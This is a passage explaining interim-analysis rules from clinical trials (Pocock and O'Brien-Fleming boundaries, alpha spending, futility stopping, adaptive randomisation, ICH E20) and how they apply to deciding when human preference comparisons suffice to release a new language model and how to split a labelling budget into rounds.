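These figures follow from how Z behaves as data accumulate, which *An Introduction to Group Sequential Methods* (Lewis, 2023) explains for trial planners. The average value of Z is the true effect multiplied by the square root of the information, and the information grows in proportion to the number of patients. If a treatment improves outcomes by half a standard deviation, Z averages 2.5 with 50 patients in each group and 3.5 with 100. If the treatment does nothing, Z averages zero however long the trial runs, but it still fluctuates, so each look is another opportunity to find an extreme value by chance.

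The correlation between Z at two looks is √(I₁/I₂), where I₁ and I₂ are the amounts of information at the earlier and later looks. For a look halfway through and one at the end, that is √0.5, or 0.71. Because the looks share data, their false positives partly overlap, so five looks have a false-positive rate of 14%, compared with 23% for five independent tests.

Repeated interim looks can also raise the false-positive rate of Bayesian methods. *Adaptive designs in critical care trials* (Li, Cornelius and colleagues, 2023) simulated trials that stopped once the probability of a difference between treatments exceeded 99%. With more than one interim look, the false-positive rate was well above 5%.

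### The Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries

A group sequential design fixes the problem by setting a stopping boundary for each look before the trial starts. The team then proceeds as follows:

1. It chooses the overall false-positive rate, usually 5%, and the power, which is the chance of detecting the treatment effect it hopes for.
2. It decides how many analyses to run and when.
3. It sets a threshold for Z at each analysis so that the false positives from all of them add up to the chosen rate.
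4. It enlarges the planned trial slightly to restore the power lost to the stricter thresholds.
5. At each look, it stops if Z has crossed the threshold and otherwise carries on.

In 1977, Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every analysis. Two years later, O'Brien and Fleming proposed one that starts very strict and relaxes with each analysis. With K equally spaced analyses, their threshold at analysis k is c√(K/k), where c is the threshold at the final analysis. The table compares the two for five analyses, four interim and one final, with a 5% false-positive rate and 90% power. The figures in brackets are the p-values an ordinary test would give at each threshold.

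| Analysis | Share of data | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 (0.016) | 4.56 (0.000005) |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 (0.016) | 3.23 (0.0013) |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.63 (0.0084) |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.28 (0.023) |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.04 (0.041) |
| Maximum sample size, compared with a single analysis | | +20.7% | +2.6% |
| Expected sample size if the treatment works as hoped | | −31.5% | −25.0% |

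Suppose a trial with a single analysis would need 168 patients. With Pocock's boundary, it might need up to 203, but it would use 115 on average if the treatment worked as hoped. With O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, the maximum would be 173 and the average 126.

Pocock's boundary saves more on average, but if a trial runs to the end and Z is 2.2, it would not count the trial as a success, although an ordinary test and O'Brien and Fleming's boundary both would. A team that can't run a much larger trial, or that distrusts results from a small share of the data, would probably prefer O'Brien and Fleming's.

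The Haybittle-Peto boundary is simpler. It stops a trial at an interim look only if Z reaches 3, and it leaves the final threshold close to 1.96. It reduces statistical power only slightly, but it seldom stops a trial early.

### Spending the false-positive rate

These boundaries require the team to know in advance when each look will happen, but patients may enrol slowly, or the committee that reviews the data may have to move a meeting. In 1983, Lan and DeMets proposed a more flexible approach called alpha spending, after α, the usual symbol for the false-positive rate. The team decides in advance how much of this rate the trial may have used up by the time it has any given share of its data.

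One family of spending functions is α × t^ρ, where t is the share of the data collected and a larger ρ makes the spending start more slowly. With ρ = 1, a trial has spent half of α by the halfway point. It would have spent 62% by then with a function that approximates Pocock's boundary, and 6% with one that approximates O'Brien and Fleming's.

Suppose a trial looks at its data halfway through and again at the end, and counts only results in the treatment's favour. Its budget is 2.5%. With ρ = 1, it can spend half of that, 1.25%, at the first look, so the first threshold is 2.24, the value that Z would exceed 1.25% of the time by chance. The final threshold is about 2.13, which gives another 1.25% chance of staying below 2.24 at the first look and then crossing at the end.

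If the look comes at 60% of the data instead, the team puts 0.6 into the function and recalculates. It can also add a look it hadn't planned. But it shouldn't decide when to look based on how promising the results seem, because that can raise the false-positive rate again.

The CORRECT trial, which tested the drug regorafenib against advanced bowel cancer, shows why this flexibility is useful. Its team planned interim looks at 30% and 70% of the deaths needed for the final analysis, but the looks took place at 52% and 74%. The trial stopped at the second look because the drug was working.

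### Stopping for futility

A trial can also stop because it has little chance of succeeding, which statisticians call stopping for futility. One way to judge this is conditional power, the probability that the trial will cross its final threshold given the data so far. If no further interim looks remain, it is

Φ( (Z√t + m(1 − t) − c) / √(1 − t) )

Here t is the share of the data collected so far, c is the final threshold, and m is the average final value of Z under an assumed treatment effect. Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the number in brackets.

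A trial's chance of success depends heavily on the assumed effect. Suppose Z is only 0.5 at the halfway point and the final threshold is 1.96. If the treatment works as well as the team originally hoped, with m = 3.24, the trial still has a 51% chance. If the effect seen so far is the true one, m is 0.71 and the chance is 4%. A team may continue a hopeless trial if it calculates only the first figure, or abandon a good treatment after a poor start if it relies on the second.

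A futility rule can be binding or non-binding. Stopping weak trials removes some that would later have produced false positives, so a binding rule lets the team set slightly lower thresholds for success. If the team then ignores the rule and continues, the false-positive rate exceeds the intended level. With a non-binding rule, the team doesn't lower the thresholds, so it remains free to continue. Lewis considers non-binding rules more common.

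In *Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials*, He, Cro and Billot (2025) calculated how adding a futility boundary to the Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming designs changes the sample size. The expected sample size fell by at least 26% for a useless treatment and at least 9% for a treatment half as effective as hoped, but the maximum rose by up to 29% with Pocock's boundary and up to 15% with O'Brien and Fleming's.

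Stopping a trial early for futility can also leave harm undetected. Li and colleagues reanalysed NICE-SUGAR, a trial of tight blood-sugar control in intensive care with about 6,000 patients. With four interim looks and an O'Brien-Fleming design, the trial would have stopped after 4,817 patients because tight control was unlikely to prove better. The full trial found that tight control was significantly harmful. If it had stopped early, doctors might have kept using tight control, and patients would have died as a result. A team should therefore decide in advance whether it needs to know that an option is worse, or only that it isn't better.

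### How many looks are worth having?

The best recent figures come from *Joint optimisation of interim timing and stopping boundaries in group sequential trials* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They chose the timing of the looks and the shape of the stopping boundary together, to minimise the expected sample size if the treatment works as hoped. Their designs can stop early only for success. All the figures are percentages of the sample size that a single analysis would need.

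| Analyses, including the last | Expected size, 90% power | Maximum size, 90% power | Expected size, 80% power | Maximum size, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 77.7% | 107.5% | 84.8% | 106.8% |
| 3 | 71.9% | 110.6% | 80.6% | 108.4% |
| 4 | 69.2% | 112.2% | 78.6% | 109.7% |
| 5 | 67.8% | 113.4% | 77.5% | 110.5% |
| 6 | 66.9% | 114.0% | 76.9% | 111.1% |
| 7 | 66.3% | 114.5% | 76.5% | 111.3% |

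At 90% power, the first interim look cuts a trial's expected sample size by 22 percentage points, the second by another 6 and the third by another 3. The sixth cuts it by less than one point.

To choose among these designs, He and colleagues proposed using the fewest analyses that bring the expected sample size within 1% of the smallest found. This rule gives six analyses at both levels of power, for savings of 33% and 23%. At 90% power, six analyses only narrowly met the 1% limit, with an expected sample size 0.94% above the minimum. When the researchers extended the search to eight analyses, the rule gave seven.

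The number six therefore depends mostly on the 1% tolerance. Based on the figures in the table, a 5% tolerance would give four analyses and a 10% tolerance would give three. Few teams know their costs precisely enough to care about 1% of the sample size, and the rule doesn't include the work of running each analysis. If each one takes weeks to prepare, three or four seem better.

The 2025 paper by He and colleagues supports this. They kept the usual stopping boundaries and optimised only the timing of up to eight interim looks. Their designs reduced the expected sample size by 8.0% to 34.4% compared with a single analysis, but after three interim looks, adding another reduced it by at most 1.8%. In HYPRESS, a trial of hydrocortisone in patients with sepsis, a fourth interim look would have reduced the expected sample size by about three patients out of 248.

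These savings depend on the treatment working. In a redesign of CORRECT with six analyses, the 2026 paper puts the expected number of deaths before the trial ends at 382 if the drug works as assumed, 575 if it works half as well, and 645 if it does nothing. A trial with a single analysis would need about 571 deaths. Without a futility boundary, interim analyses make a trial of an ineffective drug longer.

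Delayed outcomes also reduce the savings. The calculations assume that recruitment pauses at each look and that every outcome is already known. If outcomes take three months to appear and recruitment continues, patients who join in those months count towards the total even if the trial then stops.

### Can one or two looks be too few?

Li and colleagues argue that they can. Besides NICE-SUGAR, they studied ADRENAL, a trial of hydrocortisone for septic shock whose analysis included 3,658 patients. Both trials had used two interim looks with the Haybittle-Peto boundary and ran to the end. In the reanalysis, neither would have stopped early with one or two equally spaced looks under any of the methods tested. With four looks, ADRENAL would have stopped for futility after 2,926 patients, which agrees with its final finding of no significant difference.

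Li and colleagues also ran 10,000 simulations of each design. If the treatment worked, one interim look reduced the expected sample size by 12% to 27%, and nine looks reduced it by 27% to 53%. These reductions are larger than those of He and colleagues, partly because Li and colleagues measured them against the full size of each trial and did not enlarge the trials to compensate for the extra looks.

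The reanalysis is weaker evidence for more looks than it first appears. ADRENAL would have stopped at 80% of its data. Designs with one equally spaced look (at 50%) or two (at 33% and 67%) have no look at that point, but a two-look design could have put its second look there.

Timing matters most for O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, because results at an early look have almost no chance of crossing it. The table shows the interim look times that He and colleagues found best for trials with 90% power, as shares of the maximum sample size.

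| Interim looks | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 66% |
| 2 | 35%, 64% | 55%, 74% |
| 3 | 29%, 50%, 72% | 49%, 63%, 79% |
| 4 | 26%, 43%, 59%, 77% | 46%, 57%, 69%, 81% |

The HYPRESS trial used O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, with looks at 33% and 67% of the data. If the treatment had worked as hoped, the trial would have had a 1.9% chance of stopping at the first look. Moving the looks to 57% and 76% raises that chance to 27.6% and cuts the expected sample size from 263 to 253. With the best timing, an O'Brien-Fleming design can match an equally spaced one that has an extra look. For Pocock's boundary, equal spacing is close to the best.

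More looks also make the results of successful trials less accurate. A trial is more likely to stop when chance has made the treatment look better than it is, so the raw estimate from a trial that stopped early is usually too favourable. In Li and colleagues' simulations of ADRENAL, the true odds ratio was 0.79, where a figure below 1 means fewer deaths. With nine interim looks, the average estimate from the group sequential designs was 0.70. Statisticians can correct for this bias.

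### Dropping treatments along the way

When a trial compares several treatments, researchers can drop the weak ones at an interim look and continue with the rest, much as successive elimination does in a bandit problem. *Estimation of treatment effects following a sequential trial of multiple treatments* (Whitehead, Desai and Jaki, 2018) describes a design for comparing four sepsis treatments by survival to 28 days.

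A look takes place whenever each remaining treatment has 36 new outcomes, up to a total of 2,772 patients. That allows about 20 looks, or more if treatments drop out. At each look, the team compares every pair of remaining treatments using two numbers. With equal groups, the first number, S, is half the difference in survivors. The second, V, measures the information collected so far. The team drops the worse treatment if

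S ≥ 10.90 + 0.124V

Dropping a treatment at the first look requires something like 23 survivors out of 36 on one treatment and none on the other. If 50% of patients survive on one treatment and 40% on the other, then after 180 patients on each, S is 9, below the threshold of about 13.7, so both continue. After 360 on each, S is 18, above the threshold of about 16.4, so the trial drops the worse one. The trial ends when one treatment remains or when the remaining treatments are similar enough to count as joint winners.

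In simulations where one treatment was clearly better than the other three, the design picked it more than 80% of the time and dropped each inferior treatment more than 90% of the time. Trials averaged between about 1,400 and 2,400 patients, with fewer assigned to the poor treatments.

The first three of the twenty looks almost never stop the trial, and the team can't declare two treatments similar before the seventh, so the plan is closer to the advice to use three or four looks than it may seem. Each look also takes little work, since it needs only a few facts about each patient and whether the patient survived, so the team has less reason to limit the number of looks.

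### Changing the odds of each treatment

Response-adaptive randomisation gradually assigns more patients to whichever treatment is doing better, rather than dropping a treatment. The appeal is ethical, because fewer patients should receive the worse treatment, but the method has several known problems.

Unequal groups provide less information than equal groups with the same total number of patients. The information in a comparison is proportional to n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. If 90% of patients receive the better treatment, a two-group trial needs about 2.8 times as many patients to be as precise as one with equal groups. Fewer patients receive the worse treatment than with an equal split, but the trial takes much longer, and patients outside it wait longer to learn which treatment is better.

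Changes over time can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and survival is 40% in the first half of a trial and 60% in the second because later patients are less ill. In the first half, the team assigns 100 patients to each treatment. Treatment A happens to look slightly better, so in the second half the team assigns 150 patients to A and 50 to B. Overall survival is then 52% on A and about 47% on B. Comparing patients only within the same period removes this bias, but the team has to plan for it.

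Early luck can also strongly affect which treatment patients get. In a 1985 American trial, doctors tested a heart-lung machine on newborns with respiratory failure. The first baby received the machine and survived, and the second received conventional treatment and died. The method then assigned the next ten to the machine, and all of them survived. Many doctors were unconvinced because the control group had only one patient.

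Dropping arms avoids some of these difficulties because the trial still divides new patients equally among the remaining treatments. It is usually the safer option for a team that wants both a trustworthy comparison and good outcomes during the trial.

### What regulators require

Regulators have long accepted group sequential designs. Lewis notes that a company wouldn't normally need to consult them before using one, as long as it sets its stopping rules in advance. Regulators look more closely at designs that change the trial in other ways.

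The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, has been preparing its first guideline on adaptive trial designs. It endorsed a draft, ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials E20* (2025), that June. According to pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials*, the main principles are controlling false positives, estimating treatment effects soundly and protecting the trial's integrity. The draft also covers Bayesian designs.

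The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the text that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) and marked it as non-binding and "not for implementation". Public consultation in the European Union ran until the end of November 2025. In June 2026, ICH's assembly finalized a guideline on good clinical practice but not E20, and the next assembly was due in November.

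*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies generally welcomed the draft but objected to one requirement, that they justify choosing an adaptive design. They argued that this takes more effort than justifying a conventional one.

The FDA's existing guidance on adaptive designs also covers who may know what an interim look found. *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* explains that companies should, as far as possible, keep investigators and participants from learning about any changes. If a look leads to a larger trial, for example, the company could tell hospitals only that recruitment hasn't reached its target yet. Doctors who learned the new target might work out how well the treatment was doing and start to treat or assess their patients differently.

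## Which interim-analysis rules fit a labelling pipeline?

A team can use the interim-analysis rules from clinical trials to decide when it has enough human comparisons to release a new model, reject it or stop evaluating it. It can't use them to decide how many rounds to run, because a trial tests the same treatment throughout, while each round of preference collection produces a different model. Results from one model are only indirect evidence about the next.

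### Testing one new model

Suppose a team has retrained its model and wants to know whether raters prefer the new version. For a single test with a 5% false-positive rate and 90% power, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, puts the number of comparisons at about

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

where δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. Detecting a win rate of 55% therefore takes about 1,050 comparisons. With five equally spaced looks, the maximum rises to about 1,075 with O'Brien and Fleming's boundary and about 1,265 with Pocock's. The table converts the two boundaries into the win rate that the new model needs at each look.

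| Look | Pocock: comparisons so far | Pocock: win rate needed | O'Brien-Fleming: comparisons so far | O'Brien-Fleming: win rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 57.6% | 215 | 65.5% |
| 2 | 506 | 55.4% | 430 | 57.8% |
| 3 | 759 | 54.4% | 645 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 1,012 | 53.8% | 860 | 53.9% |
| 5 | 1,265 | 53.4% | 1,075 | 53.1% |

Say the team uses Pocock's boundary and the new model wins 134 of the first 253 comparisons, or 53.0%. That is below the boundary of 57.6%, so the raters continue comparing. After 506 comparisons the new model has won 283, or 55.9%, which is above the boundary of 55.4%. The team stops and releases the model after about half the comparisons a single test would need. With O'Brien and Fleming's boundary and the same win rate, the team would have stopped at the third look, after 645 comparisons.

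If the true win rate is 55%, the evaluation takes about 720 comparisons on average with Pocock's boundary and 790 with O'Brien and Fleming's. If the two models are equally good, at least 95% of evaluations use the maximum number of comparisons.

A futility rule ends a test early when the new model is unlikely to pass. Suppose the model has won only 245 of the first 506 comparisons. To pass at the final analysis, it would have to win 57% of the remaining 759. Even if its true win rate were 55%, it would have only about a 17% chance of doing that, so most teams would abandon the model.

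Stopping at 506 comparisons instead of 1,050 saves about $950 at $1.75 per comparison, and perhaps a day of work for a team the size of Liu and colleagues'. Both savings are small compared with the money and time needed for a round of 10,000 labels.

Interim looks are more useful when the gain is small, because confirming a small gain takes many more comparisons. Before CharacterFlywheel's public launch, Nie and colleagues had people compare each new version with the previous one, and the new version won between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. Confirming a win rate of 52.5% takes about 4,200 comparisons, and confirming 50.2% takes more than 600,000. If a team considers a new model worth releasing only if it wins more than 52% of the time, it needs about 2,900 comparisons to be sure of that, even if the true rate is 55%.

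Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons to estimate δ before setting the budget. This can rule out a hopeless plan, but not much more. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 comparisons, which implies a budget of about 730 comparisons. The margin of error on that 56% is 14 points, so the true win rate could easily be below 50%. It seems safer to base the budget on the smallest gain that would justify a release.

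All these figures count only independent comparisons with a clear winner. If a fifth of judgements are ties, collecting 1,050 decisive ones requires about 1,310 in total. Comparisons from the same conversation also tend to agree. Nie and colleagues' annotators compared two answers at every turn, and the team continued the conversation with one of the two, picked at random. This kept the history from favouring either model, but the turns still shared a topic and a rater. With ten turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.1 between them, 1,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 530 independent ones.

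*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies Pocock's method to 1,000 pairs of vision-language models, using scores from a public leaderboard. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the method usually saved at least 60% of the evaluation. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically needed all the data. In a simulated release decision, where a new model had to beat the current one by at least 2 points, the method used 63% of the examples on average. A program scored all the answers, and Arviv and colleagues leave human annotation to future work.

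A team can plan ahead for a last look that is promising but not conclusive. In the "promising zone" design Lewis describes, the team decides before the trial to enlarge the sample by a set margin if an interim result falls in a certain range. If the team follows the rules, this doesn't raise the false-positive rate. Buying more comparisons until the result is significant would bring back the problem of repeated testing.

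### When to stop paying for rounds

A futility rule can also be adapted to the question of whether to buy another round, but the team then has to make assumptions about a model that doesn't exist yet. Suppose it predicts that the next round will add m percentage points of win rate over the current model, give or take a standard deviation of s, and that a round pays for itself if it adds at least g points. The chance of that is

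Φ((m − g)/s)

where Φ is again the normal probability.

For example, suppose the last three models won 58%, 55% and 53% of comparisons with their predecessors. The gains above 50% are 8, 5 and 3 points, each about 0.6 times the one before, so the team predicts a gain of 1.8 points from the next round, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If a round costs $20,000 and the company values each point at $10,000, the round has to add at least 2 points to cover its cost, and the chance of that is 45%.

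But a chance below 50% isn't a reason to stop, because the team can keep the old model if the new one turns out worse. What matters is the expected gain when bad outcomes count as zero:

m × Φ(m/s) + s × φ(m/s)

where φ is the height of the normal curve. With these numbers it is 1.88 points, worth $18,800, so the round isn't quite worth buying. If the standard deviation were 3 points instead of 1.5, the expected gain would be 2.31 points and the round would be worth buying. Uncertainty about the next model is therefore a reason to continue, as long as the team can tell a better model from a worse one. For a gain of 1.8 points, telling them apart takes about 8,100 comparisons, which could cost as much as the round.

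The prediction of 1.8 points is the weak part, because each of the three gains has a margin of error of three points if it comes from 1,000 comparisons. Even if the true gains were equal, three rounds would produce a spread this wide about one time in twelve. If the true gain was 5.3 points in every round, the next round might be worth $53,000.

Even with exact measurements, the team has to assume that gains keep shrinking in the same way. That assumption holds only if the training method, prompts, guidelines and raters stay roughly the same. It fails too if a later round fixes a fault that earlier rounds left, as in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, where training did not largely suppress the bias until round five. A team that judged the next round by the last one would have stopped after CharacterFlywheel's failed V12, just before one of the best releases.

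A small sample of new labels would be better evidence than the trend. The team could have raters compare 500 pairs of answers from the latest model and check how often the reward model predicts their choices. With 500 labels, the margin of error is about four points, small enough to detect a drop as large as the one in Nie and colleagues' reward model. A large drop suggests that the reward model could learn from another round, but doesn't prove it, because accuracy also falls when the answers are closer in quality.

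### False gains over many releases

The more releases a team tests, the more likely it is to find a false gain. If eight releases are no better than their predecessors and each test has a 5% chance of finding a false gain, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. The two-sided test in the example above splits the 5% equally between false gains and false losses, which lowers the chance to 18%.

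The simplest remedy is to divide the error rate by the number of tests. With eight releases, each test uses an error rate of 0.625% instead of 5%, and detecting a 55% win rate takes about 1,610 comparisons instead of 1,050. If the team still collects only 1,050, the power of each test falls from 90% to about 69%.

This may not be a good trade. Releasing a model that is only as good as the old one doesn't harm users, while a stricter test rejects more real improvements. Even with 90% power per test, the chance of detecting all eight of eight real gains is only 43%. Strictness makes more sense for claims such as "every release this year improved the model", or for changes that are hard to reverse.

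A team can also compare the latest model with a much older one. If each release wins only 51% of comparisons with its predecessor, confirming any single gain takes about 26,000 comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the eighth release would beat the original model 58% of the time, which takes only about 420 comparisons to confirm. Nie and colleagues similarly compared their models with GPT-4o. Their win rate against it rose from 37.4% for V3 to 46.2% for V7, a much clearer sign of progress than the narrow wins between neighbouring versions.

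The number of tests grows further when a team checks each release on several kinds of task. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) compares a larger language model with a smaller one in ten categories of a sentence-completion benchmark, while limiting the chance of any false gain across all ten to 5%. Without such a limit, the chance of at least one false gain in ten independent tests at 5% would be about 40%.

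Dividing the error rate also requires knowing how many releases there will be. A team that doesn't know could give each release half of the remaining error rate, but the eighth test would then get only 0.02%. According to *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (2025), statisticians have used e-values, described below, to develop tests for hypotheses that arrive one after another.

### Reusing the evaluation prompts

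Dividing the error rate doesn't help if the team has already used the evaluation set to choose the model. Suppose it trains ten checkpoints that are all exactly as good as the current model, and tests each with 1,000 comparisons. The best of the ten will appear to win about 52.4% of the time by luck. To avoid this, the team should choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and test it on another.

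Reusing the same prompts over many rounds has a slower effect. Each time the team changes its training data or settings because of a result on those prompts, the model fits them a little better. Nie and colleagues kept their evaluation conversations completely separate from their training conversations, and periodically replaced the prompts behind their reward-model win rates. Replacing prompts makes scores from different months harder to compare, but a team can avoid most of this by running the old and new models on the same fresh prompts.

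### Why adaptively collected labels mislead

Labels bought for training usually give a poor measure of quality, because the team chose which comparisons to label for other reasons. Suppose 80% of users' prompts are about writing and 20% are about mathematics, and the new model wins 50% of comparisons on writing and 70% on mathematics. Its true win rate is 54%. If the team spends half its labels on mathematics because those comparisons are more informative, the raw win rate is 60%.

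The standard correction weights each label in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. In this example, writing labels get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and mathematics labels get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which brings the estimate back to 54%. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to leaderboards that choose which models to compare next. It shows that if human preferences don't quite follow the Bradley-Terry formula, ignoring the unequal chances of selection can put models in the wrong order even with unlimited data.

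Using early results to decide whether to collect more data also biases the estimated win rate. Suppose a model's true win rate is 50%, and the team collects 100 comparisons, then buys another 100 only if the model is ahead. A low early estimate becomes final, while new data tend to pull a high one back toward 50%, so the final estimates average about 49%.

Stopping early for success has the opposite effect. Whitehead and colleagues correct for it by going back to the first look, whose estimate is unbiased because no stopping rule has affected it yet. Their method can be applied to the model that won 283 of 506 comparisons:

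1. Draw 253 of the 506 results at random, as one possible version of the first batch.
2. Discard the draw if it would have stopped the evaluation at the first look.
3. Repeat many times and average the win rates of the remaining draws.

The answer is about 55.0%, compared with the raw figure of 55.9%.

Significance tests can also fail on data collected by a bandit algorithm. Hirano and Porter (2023) explain in *Asymptotic Representations for Sequential Decisions, Adaptive Experiments, and Batched Bandits* that when two options are equally good, the algorithm doesn't settle on a predictable split between them. The usual test statistic then doesn't follow a normal distribution, however large the sample.

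A batch-wise estimator avoids this by comparing the options only within each batch, where the split is fixed, and then taking a weighted average of the differences. Kemper and Rostam-Afschar (2026), in *Earning While Learning*, give an example with four batches of four observations. The differences between options A and B are 0.5, 0, 0.667 and 0.667. Each difference is weighted by √(n_A n_B/(n_A + n_B)), which is 1 for the two evenly split batches and 0.87 for the two split three to one. The weighted average is 0.443, compared with 0.433 from pooling all 16 observations.

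In their simulations with ten batches of five observations and no true difference, the ordinary analysis had a false-positive rate of 7.6% and the batch-wise analysis 6.2%, against a target of 5%. They recommend about 20 observations per batch, which any labelling round exceeds. The batch-wise estimator is useful only for options that stay the same between batches, such as two finished models, because averaging over rounds of training would mix results from different models.

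For most teams, the easiest solution is a separate evaluation set, with prompts drawn at random from those the model will face. The team can then choose training labels however it likes.

An AI judge can make that set cheaper. Suppose the judge prefers the new model on 60% of 10,000 unlabelled prompts. On 500 random prompts that people also labelled, the judge prefers it 61% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time. The judge's rate is 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 54%. Sargent and colleagues' method works roughly like this, but it also adds weights to account for adaptive sampling and relies less on the judge when it predicts people's preferences poorly. In their synthetic experiments, it cut evaluation costs by up to 53%. They also prove that with an imperfect judge, some human comparisons must still be sampled at random throughout.

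### Checking the results at any time

Group sequential boundaries suit a team that looks at its data on a schedule, but many teams have a dashboard that updates with every label. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranking 200 times as results came in. Methods designed to keep the error rate at 5% for a single check produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

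E-values allow unlimited looks at the data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them through gambling. If you start with $1 and bet a tenth of your money on the new model in every comparison, a win multiplies your money by 1.1 and a loss by 0.9. When the models are equally good, the game is fair, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $40 to 1 in 40, or 2.5%. That limit matches the chance of a false gain in the two-sided test, and it holds however often you check.

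With 283 wins and 223 losses, the team would have 1.1²⁸³ × 0.9²²³, or about $32. That is less than the $40 needed to stop, so the team would continue, whereas it could have stopped under Pocock's boundary. Unlimited looks require more comparisons. If the true win rate is 55%, the team would need to allow for a maximum of roughly 1,400 comparisons to have a 90% chance of reaching $40, compared with 1,265 for Pocock's five looks and 1,050 for one.

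The size of the bet matters too. Betting a tenth of your money is ideal if the true win rate is 55%, but at 52% you would slowly lose money despite betting on the better model. Khosravi and Huo address this by splitting the starting money between five gamblers, who bet between 3% and 50% of what they have.

A confidence sequence uses the same idea to produce a range of plausible win rates. The team plays a separate game against every possible win rate and keeps the rates against which it hasn't won too much. The resulting range has, say, a 95% chance of containing the true win rate at every look simultaneously.

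Unlike a fixed test, these methods let a team extend an inconclusive evaluation even if it didn't plan to. If the money stands at $15 after 1,000 comparisons, the team can collect another 500 and continue from $15. When the next round produces a new model, the betting starts again from $1. This approach is closely related to the methods used in clinical trials. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that the main tools of adaptive trials are formally equivalent to tests built from sequences of e-values.

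### Who uses these rules?

Researchers have recently proposed many such methods for evaluating language models. SERPANT, from *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models*, is the closest to a labelling pipeline. It tests pairs of models on human preferences as they arrive and uses a kind of tournament to choose later comparisons. It limits the chance of any false ranking claim, however often researchers check the results.

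Other methods measure a model's score on a benchmark. In *CELEUS*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues reached their target precision with 54% to 62% fewer samples than competing methods, partly by picking the most informative samples. But in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) found that choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better, in part because a rule that rarely selects certain questions forces the gambler to make small bets.

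*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, presents a tool that stops running trials when the estimate is precise enough, whether the result is good or bad. In nine tests, it cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials, and the scores differed from those of the full run by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The plan repeated every question ten times, which left many trials to cut. The tool stops less readily when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because stopping early could miss rare events. A labelling team that checks for rare harmful answers would need a similar safeguard.

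The savings shrink when two models perform similarly, as models from successive rounds of one pipeline often do. According to the survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), separating such models can take almost the whole benchmark.

Nobody seems to have published a preference-labelling pipeline that used a stopping boundary or an e-value to decide on a release, or a futility rule to end collection. Nie and colleagues tested each release for a fixed seven days, usually with 10% of traffic in each group, and reported 95% confidence intervals. Waiting for the full week avoids the problem of repeated looks, and a company with millions of users has little need to save data. But they also ran such tests on promising changes to the training method, and they describe no correction for the number of tests.

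## How should a fixed budget be split into rounds?

In a simple cost model with plausible prices, a team with $500,000 should run about three rounds, though anything from two to five works nearly as well. The best number depends mostly on what a round costs beyond its labels and on how much fresh answers help compared with extra labels. A team can measure the extra cost of a round fairly easily, but the benefit of fresh answers is very hard to measure.

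### A simple cost model

Suppose each round costs F on top of its labels, each label costs c, and the whole budget is B. With M rounds, the team can afford N = (B − MF)/c labels. Suppose also that quality rises as

a ln M + b ln N

so each doubling of the rounds adds a fixed amount of quality, and so does each doubling of the labels. The first term has the same form as the gain from extra rounds in Gao and colleagues' formula, and the second is a convenient guess. Nobody has fitted this equation to real rounds of human labels, so the results are an illustration.

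Near M rounds, one more adds about a/M to quality. It also uses up money for F/c labels, which would have added about bF/(B − MF). The best number of rounds makes these equal:

M = (B/F) × a/(a + b)

The team therefore spends a share a/(a + b) of its budget on running rounds and the rest on labels. For example, suppose the budget is $500,000, each label costs $5, and running a round costs $30,000, which might cover 2,000 evaluation comparisons and $20,000 of computing and staff time. If doubling the labels helps four times as much as doubling the rounds (b = 4a), the formula gives 3.3 rounds and 80,000 labels. With exactly three rounds, the team can afford 82,000 labels.

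The price of a label doesn't appear in the formula, so if labels become cheaper and F stays the same, the team should buy more of them in the same number of rounds. The other inputs matter a lot, as the table shows for a budget of $500,000.

| Cost of a round, F | b = a | b = 4a | b = 9a |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| $30,000 | 8.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| $60,000 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| $100,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

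Being slightly off the best number of rounds loses little quality. In the main example, where three rounds is best, running two or five loses as much quality as discarding 3% of the labels. Running only one loses as much as discarding 13%, and running eight loses as much as discarding 19%. But if fresh answers matter as much as extra labels (b = a), eight rounds is best, and stopping at three loses as much as discarding 41% of the labels.

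A team knows B and c in advance and can work out F after one round. F should include the cost of delay. If each week of delay costs $10,000 and a round adds three weeks, F rises from $30,000 to $60,000, and the best number of rounds falls from 3.3 to 1.7.

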